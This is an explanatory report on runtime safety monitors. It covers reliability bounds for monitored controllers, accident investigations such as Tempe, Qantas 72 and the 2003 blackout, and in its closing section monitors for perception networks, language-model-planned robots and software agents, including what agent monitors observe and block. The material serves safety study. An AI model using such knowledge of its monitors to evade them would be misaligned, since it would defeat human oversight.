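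Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that this problem affects monitors as well as duplicate programs, although engineers often assume that monitors avoid it because they do a simpler and different job from the controller. Popov and Strigini add that a monitor's coverage cannot be defined without reference to its controller, because the controller's mistakes determine what the monitor has to catch.

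In the example, the monitor averts 999 of the 1,099 demands that the network creates, so its coverage is only 91 per cent. It detects 99.9 per cent of all obstacles, but the ones that the network misses are mostly in low sun. A test with randomly chosen obstacles would therefore overstate the monitor's coverage.

### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to avoid the covariance. The idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim it was faultless, so it only had to work in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults at all.

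For the simple part, Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. A perfect monitor never fails, however long it is in use. (They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can calculate separately.) Their argument has four steps:

1. If the controller works, there is no accident.
2. If the controller fails and the monitor is perfect, there is no accident either.
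3. An accident therefore requires a controller failure and an imperfect monitor. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect monitor fails every time the controller does.
4. A monitor is either perfect or imperfect before any particular situation arises. If the two probabilities are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect reveals nothing about whether the controller will fail next time, so multiplying them is legitimate.

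If p_np is the probability that the monitor is not perfect, the result is:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_np

If a controller fails once in 1,000 situations and its monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

The cautious assumption in step 3 removes the covariance, but it can make the bound understate a monitor's benefit. The monitor that misses obstacles in low sun prevents 91 per cent of collisions, yet it is certainly imperfect, so p_np is 1 and the bound gives it no safety credit.

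Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If the controller fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for faults that affect both. They suggest setting C to 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 situations.

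As the two estimates improve, this allowance soon dominates the total. If both improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby accept that this may be a reason to distrust claims of extreme reliability. It may also mean that their allowance is too crude for systems that need such reliability.

### Missed demands and false interventions

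The shutdown system at Sizewell B acts only when something goes wrong, but a vehicle's controller works continuously. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from missed demands separately from the risk of false interventions:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

| Symbol | Missed demands | Symbol | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Harm done by one missed demand | c₂ | Harm done by one false intervention |
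| F_A | How often the controller creates a demand | F_B2 | How often the monitor would intervene without need if it had a fault of this kind |
| P_B1 | Probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss demands | P_B2 | Probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it intervene without need |
| M₁ | Rate of missed demands caused by shared parts, such as a sensor | M₂ | Rate of false interventions caused by shared parts |

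A fault that makes the monitor miss demands matters only when the controller makes a mistake, which is rare, but a fault that makes it intervene unnecessarily can cause trouble at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider a P_B1 of 10⁻³ very useful, but say that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false interventions are dangerous. But a P_B2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough if tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely intervene unnecessarily.

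The delivery vehicle has one demand per 1,000 hours, a P_B1 of 10⁻³ and no shared parts, so missed demands cause at most one accident per million hours. The monitor also brakes for plastic bags, so P_B2 is 1, and unnecessary stops at the rate assumed earlier add another accident per million hours. Even if the monitor never missed a demand, the total would only halve.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows how harmful a false intervention can be. In May 1997, the Airbus A300 stalled several times and rolled rapidly. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays as they tried to recover. The monitor worked exactly as specified, but the roll rates were real and came from a violent manoeuvre rather than an electronic fault.

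Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor perfect if it always carries out its rule correctly, even if the rule is a poor guide to danger. They treat how well the rule matches the danger as a matter of reliability, because it varies between situations. This limits how useful the bound is for a road vehicle. The program that compares a distance with a threshold might be perfect, but the scanner that measures the distance will miss some obstacles, and those misses bring the covariance back into the calculation.

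A better rule can reduce both kinds of error. The Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 had an independent low-fuel warning, but another computer discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks. This check would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight, and they think it is unlikely to cause false alarms.

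### Where the numbers could come from

Developers can estimate the controller's failure probability by testing it in randomly chosen situations, if each kind of situation is as common in the tests as in real use and they can reliably tell whether the controller failed. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴.

The probability that the monitor is imperfect is a judgement based on proofs, analysis and tests. Littlewood and Rushby find values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody had experience making such estimates. A single failure in the final tests would show that the monitor is imperfect and invalidate the estimate.

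Successful tests support the claim less than one might expect, because a perfect monitor and one that fails once in 100 million situations will both pass any realistic test. In their earlier work, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, had found that, under the most cautious assumptions, even endless success would not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which allows a failure probability of up to a very small number, ε. The bound becomes:

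P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_nqp) + p_A × p_nqp

Here p_nqp is the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect. Assessors choose ε so that a quasi-perfect monitor will probably never fail during its service life. For instance, if a reactor needs its protection twice a year for 50 years, the protection has 100 chances to fail, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives it a 99 per cent chance of never failing.

With the earlier values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², an ε of 10⁻⁷ barely changes the bound of 10⁻⁵, but an ε of 10⁻⁴ makes it eleven times as high.

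Zhao and colleagues calculate how far successful tests can reduce p_nqp when ε is 10⁻⁶. The table shows the upper limit on p_nqp for a sceptical assessor, who initially gives the monitor at least a 22 per cent chance of being perfect, and for a confident one, who initially gives it at least a 90 per cent chance.

| Tests without a failure | Sceptical assessor | Confident assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
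| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

The numbers are only illustrative. The 22 per cent comes from a 1980s experiment in which 6 of 27 programs written for the same task never failed in testing. A hundred thousand successful tests of the monitor would hardly change the sceptic's mind, so most of the confidence has to come from its simplicity and the proofs about it.

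An assessor's remaining doubt can affect the system's expected failure probability more than the claimed values do. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the controller's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and 95 per cent confident that p_nqp is below 10⁻². If the assessor can say nothing more, the system's expected failure probability could be as high as about 5 per cent, because both claims might be wrong together and both the controller and the monitor useless. If the assessor is also certain that the two values are at most 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ respectively, the limit falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A safety case therefore needs a credible worst case for each part as well as a good estimate.

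### When a better controller makes the car less safe

All these calculations describe a fixed controller, but developers keep changing learned controllers. Popov and Strigini warned that improving the controller could make the whole system less safe. For example, a developer might fix a fault that the monitor always caught and introduce a rarer one that it misses.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead using conventional software and lidar, a laser scanner that the network did not use. If a crash was imminent, it braked.

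Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes at four traffic levels with four random variations of each. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The team recorded every run without the monitor, then replayed the network's actions with the monitor on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it out of the dangerous situation.

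These are the results with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the stage 5 network crashed 26 per cent less than the stage 2 network, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more. It made fewer dangerous mistakes, but a larger share of them were of kinds the monitor could not handle.

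The same reversal occurred at the other three traffic levels, where the stage 5 car with its monitor crashed 4 to 14 per cent more often than the stage 2 car. The stage 5 car averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre over all four levels. Developers who had reused the coverage measured at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, 39 per cent too low.

Training did not always have this effect. The stage 5 car was safer than the stage 1 car both with and without the monitor, although coverage had fallen. The monitor also reduced crashes at every stage, but by design it could not cause harm in the experiment. On a real road, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a network might learn bold manoeuvres that are safe unless the monitor interrupts them.

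False alarms were common in the simulation, occurring in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the checks made when no crash was imminent. At ten simulation steps per second, this would average two to six a minute. Some may have been early warnings of a real crash, because the team counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false.

The car was also far from ready for the road. Even at stage 5, it crashed about every two to three kilometres without the monitor. This gave Terrosi and colleagues plenty of crashes to study, but they say their numbers do not apply to real vehicles or show whether the effect is common or rare. The five versions came from a single course of training, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment with a more mature car. Still, the experiment shows the effect can occur, so anyone writing a safety case cannot simply assume it won't.

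### What an update invalidates

The design in ASTM F3269 is attractive partly because developers should be able to change the controller without recertifying the whole system. But Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the monitor together every time the learned part changes.

Which of these applies depends on what the safety case claims about the monitor. A proof that the monitor will brake in time, whatever the network commands, remains valid after an update. An estimate of the probability that the monitor is perfect also remains valid, provided the update doesn't introduce new shared parts. Developers who use Littlewood and Rushby's bound need only a new estimate of the controller's failure probability.

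Coverage measured before the update no longer applies afterwards, because it describes how well the monitor handled the old network's mistakes. The aim of F3269 is therefore realistic for a monitor that can enforce its limits on any controller under the permitted conditions, but not for one like the simulated lidar monitor, which prevented only 54 to 76 per cent of crashes.

The delivery vehicle's monitor is a mixture of the two. Its braking rule works for any network, but its sensor detects some obstacles better than others. If a retrained network stops missing parked vans but starts missing thin posts, which the sensor often misses too, coverage falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

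Measuring the combined system again takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle has at most one accident per million hours, the developers would need about three million hours of accident-free driving. A fleet that drives two million hours a year would take 18 months, and by then the developers might have retrained the network dozens of times.

Measuring coverage separately does not avoid this problem. Showing 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000 successes in a row, as with the rockets' flight safety systems, and the vehicle would again have to drive three million hours to encounter that many demands.

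Developers can produce demands faster by injecting faults, but the result describes the monitor's performance only against those faults. Popov and Strigini accept this method for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, because stronger radiation can produce the same kinds of error more often. Artificial software faults may not resemble real ones at all, so in principle the true coverage could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Terrosi and colleagues avoided artificial faults by using the errors that the new network made in a simulator, but the simulated streets still have to resemble real ones.

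### Measuring the trade between missed demands and false interventions

The following invented settings for the delivery vehicle's monitor show why developers should compare total harm when choosing its sensitivity. As before, the network creates 1,000 demands per million hours, each missed demand causes an accident, and one in 1,000 false interventions injures somebody.

| Setting | Coverage | False interventions per million hours | Accidents from missed demands | Accidents from false interventions | Total accidents |
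|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 99% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Medium sensitivity | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| High sensitivity | 99.99% | 20,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 |

The setting with the highest coverage causes the most accidents. It also stops the vehicle every 50 hours, which delays deliveries even when nobody is hurt.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that show these effects. *Safety gain* is how much hazard the monitor removes, and *residual hazard* is how much remains. Together they equal the hazard without the monitor. *Availability cost* is how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job.

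The scores depend on what the developers count as harm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a neural network that detected pedestrians. The car's monitor looked for images with poor contrast and for detected objects that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran the same scene 53 times, with disturbances such as smoke and sun glare, and scored the results in two ways:

| Measure | Scored by errors in individual images | Scored by what happened to the car |
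|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rejected few good images. But without it, about 15 per cent of the runs would have ended in a crash, and it prevented only half of those crashes. It also cut the car's driving time by 80 per cent, because in this simulation a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A car that could set off again would lose less time.

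In another test, Guerin and colleagues used a monitor to check possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so wrongly rejecting a good site can be dangerous. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when the team scored its ability to reject unsafe sites, but 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone would land.

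Guerin and colleagues stress that such scores apply only to the network and operating conditions tested, so a retrained network needs new scores. Later researchers have adopted the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, uses them and points out that unnecessary interventions make a car's perception system less available.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies runtime monitors to a camera system for landing aircraft. The system's neural network was wrong on about 20 per cent of images. Three kinds of monitor working together caught about half of these errors but reduced availability by about 0.3. If that figure is the share of all images that the monitors wrongly rejected, they discarded about three good images for every error they caught. This might be acceptable for an aircraft that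 can briefly rely on another landing aid, but not for one that has to abandon its approach after each rejection.

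## What have accidents and operational use shown?

Monitors also depend on the people who install, maintain and sometimes disable them. Investigators have documented accidents in which a protection was missing, intervened wrongly or took effect too late. The F-16's ground-collision system, in contrast, has saved pilots' lives.

### Emergency braking switched off in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its automated driving system in the car, and the system was in control at the time, with an operator in the driver's seat. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set this to switch off whenever the automated system was driving.

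In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems commanded braking, which is another case of conflicting monitors.

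The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 70 | The system classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
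| 1.2 | 70 | The system classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and it was too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | 65 | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian.

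Uber's software had its own emergency response, but with strict limits. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

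If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked hard only when hard braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented this collision. Braking that increases by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 50 km/h. The system lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognizing the danger.

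Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the 20, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

This evidence comes from the system's manufacturer and assumes ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph (69 km/h), the top speed at which the system was designed to help pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, obtained similar results on a test track. At the correct speed, a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

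With the Volvo system off, the operator was the last protection. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the preceding bend. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed the recordings before the crash.

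Uber had chosen to switch off the Volvo system, so its loss was not a silent failure. The NTSB concluded that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" without fully replacing the system's capabilities. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times without such a crash, but that record had not shown that the remaining protections were adequate.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). It had resolved the objections to running both systems by changing the frequency of its own radars, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and by agreeing with Volvo which system would have priority.

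Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when this would only soften an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but only at the new, lower speed. Two people again sat in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### A false intervention on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Its flight control computers had commanded the dive to protect the aircraft from a stall, although it was not stalling.

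A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A330's computers monitor this angle and push the nose down if it exceeds a limit. At high speed, the aircraft tends to pitch up when the angle is high, so a second function also pushes the nose down. While these functions were active, the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Three separate units supplied the computers with the angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *In-flight upset* (2011) that one of them began sending brief, false readings, or spikes, about two minutes before the dive. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

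To guard against false readings, the computers compared the three values. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For shorter disturbances in unit 1 or 2, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without checking it for a sudden jump, so a second spike at that moment could get through.

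Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | A short spike, then normal readings | About 2.3° | 2.3°, kept from before the spike |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | A second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, the average of the two |
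| After 1.6 s | Normal readings | About 2.3° | A value that falls gradually to 2.3° |

Using the middle of the three values would have excluded a single false reading. Airbus had avoided this method for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft, while sensor 1 was on the left. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus's solution protected against this common-cause error but left the aircraft vulnerable to a rare error in a single unit.

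The false angle of 26 degrees triggered both functions. Together they moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The aircraft pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

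After the first dive, control passed to another flight control computer. It used the same algorithm and commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first. Redundant computers could not protect against a flaw in their shared design. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

The faulty unit's self-test did not detect the false angles, so the unit labelled them as valid. The pilots could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the part of the unit that supplied air data, but they received no message to do so. Instead, they received stall warnings, overspeed warnings and many fault messages, most of them spurious. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to find the answer in two minutes.

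The protection had worked as designed, so a check for broken components in the flight control computers would not have found the problem. Airbus had assessed, reviewed and tested the design in simulations in the early 1990s, but had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit might do.

The design did limit the danger near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle stayed too high for two seconds, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second. The second function did not operate at the low speeds that aircraft use near the ground. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to a worse outcome.

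Within eight days, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected unit if a related fault message appeared. When another Qantas A330 had the same kind of fault that December, its crew switched off the unit within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second rule and programmed the computers to reject a unit whose readings kept fluctuating. The unit's manufacturer also improved its self-test.

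### Auto-GCAS on the F-16

Uber's one-second delay and Airbus's 1.2-second rule were both meant to stop a machine from reacting to bad data. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) faced a similar problem. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, so an aircraft heading towards the ground is not necessarily in trouble.

The system had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. Collision avoidance is the system's purpose, but it comes last because an unnecessary manoeuvre could cause an accident, for example by pulling an aircraft up into another above it. Frequent interruptions would also tempt pilots to switch the system off.

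The system therefore waits until a collision is imminent and then makes a strong, simple recovery. It rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up, as it did for the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, has credited it with saving more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014.

Waiting this long makes sense because a pilot normally avoids the ground without help. A driverless vehicle has no such person on board, so its monitor may have to intervene earlier, even if this causes more false interventions. Uber's software waited as though an attentive driver were ready to take over, but the driver that night was not paying attention.

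The saves show that the system can work in real emergencies, but not what share of emergencies it handles. The system uses a stored terrain map and the aircraft's estimated position to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. An error in either could make it pull up too late or unnecessarily. Estimating its coverage would require comparing the saves with all the ground collisions it failed to prevent, including those in which it was switched off or unavailable. Estimating how often it intervenes falsely would require a separate count of false interventions relative to hours flown.

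### The delayed break-up of Starship

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on its first full test flight. The rocket strayed from its planned path, and its runtime monitor, an autonomous flight safety system, gave the command to destroy it. The rocket did not break up immediately.

In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) wrote that Starship broke up "after an unexpected delay". The letter gives neither the length of the delay nor its cause. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the system took nearly a minute to destroy the vehicle (Fortune, 2023). A rocket travelling at 500 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in a minute.

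According to the FAA's letter, the delay came after the self-destruct system had activated, though Fortune described it as a delay in the command. The difference affects what engineers have to fix, because better sensors or a faster computer would not help if the rocket holds together after receiving the command. A delivery vehicle has the same kind of problem if its monitor commands braking in time but its brakes respond late.

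A test of the required 0.999 reliability would have counted this flight as a success if it accepted any eventual break-up.

SpaceX carried out the investigation under the FAA's supervision. Its final report listed 63 corrective actions. The most prominent were changes to the rocket and the launch pad, but the list also included more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX said it had made that system more reliable.

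The FAA accepted the findings in September 2023 but said that closing the investigation did not mean flights could resume immediately (FAA, 2023). The existing licence covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to apply to change it and show that it had carried out the corrective actions. Correcting the monitor's failure thus became a condition for flying again, although a successful flight would not use the destruct system.

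### Silent alarms before the 2003 blackout

A power cut that began shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between 4 and 10 billion dollars.

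Part of the cause was that monitoring failed without any indication. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy had a computer system that alerted its control room to problems on the grid. Humans supervised the system, and the alarm could not disconnect a line or reduce demand itself.

FirstEnergy's alarm stopped working at about 14:14, and the operators did not know. A quiet alarm looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm has failed. According to BTW Media's summary of the official timeline, the company lost its first high-voltage line to contact with a tree at 15:05:41. It therefore had more than 50 minutes before then to discover the alarm failure and respond.

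By 15:57, three of the company's main transmission lines had failed. The power they had carried moved to other lines and overloaded some of them. Another major line, from Sammis to Star, failed just before 16:06, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes.

FirstEnergy's operators had other sources of information besides the alarm. According to the Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, one operator was already worried about low voltage at 13:13, an hour before the alarm failed, and asked for more support. The report lists inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy as the first group of causes.

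Another tool failed that day. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, a technician serviced equipment that updated data every five minutes, did not restore it properly, and went to lunch thinking it was working. FirstEnergy also failed to respond to a line failure within 30 minutes or warn neighbouring grids, as the industry's voluntary standards required.

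In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability council, argued that the blackout was caused by the decisions and inaction of people and organizations, such as those responsible for keeping trees away from the lines, and not by the alarm. An alarm fault alone would not have cut the power. But the operators had less chance of stopping the other failures from spreading because they did not know they had to look for trouble themselves.

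The Task Force made 46 recommendations. The first was to replace the voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Congress provided for such rules in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

### Why these cases do not give failure rates

Accident investigations overrepresent monitors that failed, because they happen only after something has gone badly wrong. When a monitor brakes correctly on an ordinary street, the only record may be a line in a log that nobody reads. With Auto-GCAS, successes are overrepresented instead, because a pilot's rescue attracts attention.

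Even a well-recorded case gives a very uncertain event rate. By the end of 2009, the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, had flown over 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only flight on which false data from one of these units had caused a dive. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ events per hour, below the usual limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. But with only one event, the true rate could have been as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence, which is above the limit.

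The ATSB found three occurrences of the underlying fault in 128 million hours of operation, all on Qantas aircraft. The unit from flight 72 had already sent false readings on a flight from Hong Kong to Perth in September 2006. The crew switched off the relevant part after about half an hour, and the aircraft did not dive. Maintenance staff later tested the system and found no further problem, so the unit stayed in use.

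The ATSB thought there had been no obvious reason to investigate that first fault in detail, because a fault in one of several redundant units usually has no effect on the flight. It also found that manufacturers often hear about a problem only if an airline removes the unit and sends it back. Airlines recorded the aircraft on which a fault had occurred, but generally not the individual unit. If someone moved that unit to another aircraft, a recurring fault would be hard to spot. The ATSB recommended keeping records of all reported problems with safety-critical units, including those that do not lead to a repair.

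False interventions are just as hard to count. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 25 collisions in which another vehicle rear-ended one of its cars during automated driving. Unnecessary braking may have contributed to some of them, but the total does not show how many. An estimate would require a record of every hard stop, a judgement about whether each was needed, and the distance driven.

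## Do the same principles hold for monitors of AI models and software agents?

The monitors described so far mostly compare a measured quantity, such as a distance or an angle, with a limit. Engineers now also monitor neural networks that interpret images, robots that follow plans written by a language model, and software agents. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and a software agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Monitors for these systems still have to detect a violation and prevent its effects in time, but they observe different things and intervene in different ways.

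| | Perception network | Robot planned by a language model | Software agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor observes | The image, the network's output and sometimes its internal activity | The steps of the plan, the motor commands and the robot's physical state | Requests to use a tool, their results, the model's written reasoning and sometimes its internal activity |
| Typical limit | The image must be of a kind that the network handles well | No forbidden steps, and speed, force and distance within bounds | The agent must keep to its permissions and instructions |
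| What the monitor can block | The use of the network's answer | A step before it begins, or a command before it reaches the motors | A request before a program carries it out |
| What can take over | Another sensor or a person | A recovery that suits the task, such as setting down a load | Often simply waiting |

### Detecting images that a network cannot handle

*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault factory that welds parts of rear axles. An inspector looks at photographs of each weld and classifies it as compliant, non-compliant or unknown. Almost all the welds are good, so the inspector's attention may drift. Renault therefore developed a neural network to make a preliminary assessment.

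The network works well only within certain ranges of brightness and blur. The developers found these ranges by altering images and measuring where performance fell sharply. The monitor measures both properties in every new image and raises an alarm if either is out of range. Its rules can be simple because it does not assess the weld.

LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 randomly selected images. The monitor's checks detected 90 to 100 per cent of the images with a medium or strong disturbance. They also raised many false alarms, which Kaakai and Raffi say a later version must reduce.

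LNE counted a success when the monitor recognized a disturbed image, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld, so these percentages do not measure coverage. If the network overlooks a crack in a sharp, well-lit photograph, the monitor raises no alarm. If the camera froze on a good picture, that picture would also pass both checks, and the network would keep assessing the same weld.

A single wrong answer from a network rarely causes an accident, because designers normally make sure that no single failure can. Kaakai and Raffi worry more about errors that persist. If a network is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be wrong three times in a row once in a million attempts. But three consecutive images of a street may all contain the same low sun, so the errors may not be independent and the chance of three in a row could be much higher. Kaakai and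 Raffi therefore propose checking recent readings and the current trend as well as the present image. They had not finished those two checks when they published.

Their paper also lists design principles from a French research programme whose partners include Airbus and Renault. Aircraft engineers would recognize two of these principles: a monitor must not share a dangerous failure mode with the network, and it must not itself have an unacceptable effect on safety.

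### Robots that follow a language model's plan

Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction like "clear the stove" into steps like "grasp the pan" and "put the pan in the sink". Other software then turns each step into motor commands. A monitor can reject a step before the robot begins it, or block a command before it reaches the motors.

Monitoring the motor commands works much as it does on other robots. A limit on the arm's speed near a person applies whether the command came from a language model or a human operator. Checking the steps is harder. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that instructions in words can leave out physical details that matter. "Put the pan in the sink" sounds harmless, but if the pan contains hot oil and the sink contains water, someone could get burned. A monitor that checks only the wording of the plan would miss this danger.

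The survey adds that the same command can have different consequences depending on the robot's physical state. Opening the gripper is safe when the pan is on the worktop, but not when the robot is holding it above somebody's foot. The monitor therefore needs information about the pan and its surroundings. If it gets this from the planner's own cameras and recognition software, one error can affect both the planner and the monitor.

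A motion monitor cannot replace a check on the plan, because even a perfectly reliable arm will carry out a bad plan. In a long task, an early mistake may not become apparent until the robot has touched something or has few ways left to recover. If the robot mistakes a full pan for an empty one at the first step, a check just before it reaches the sink comes late.

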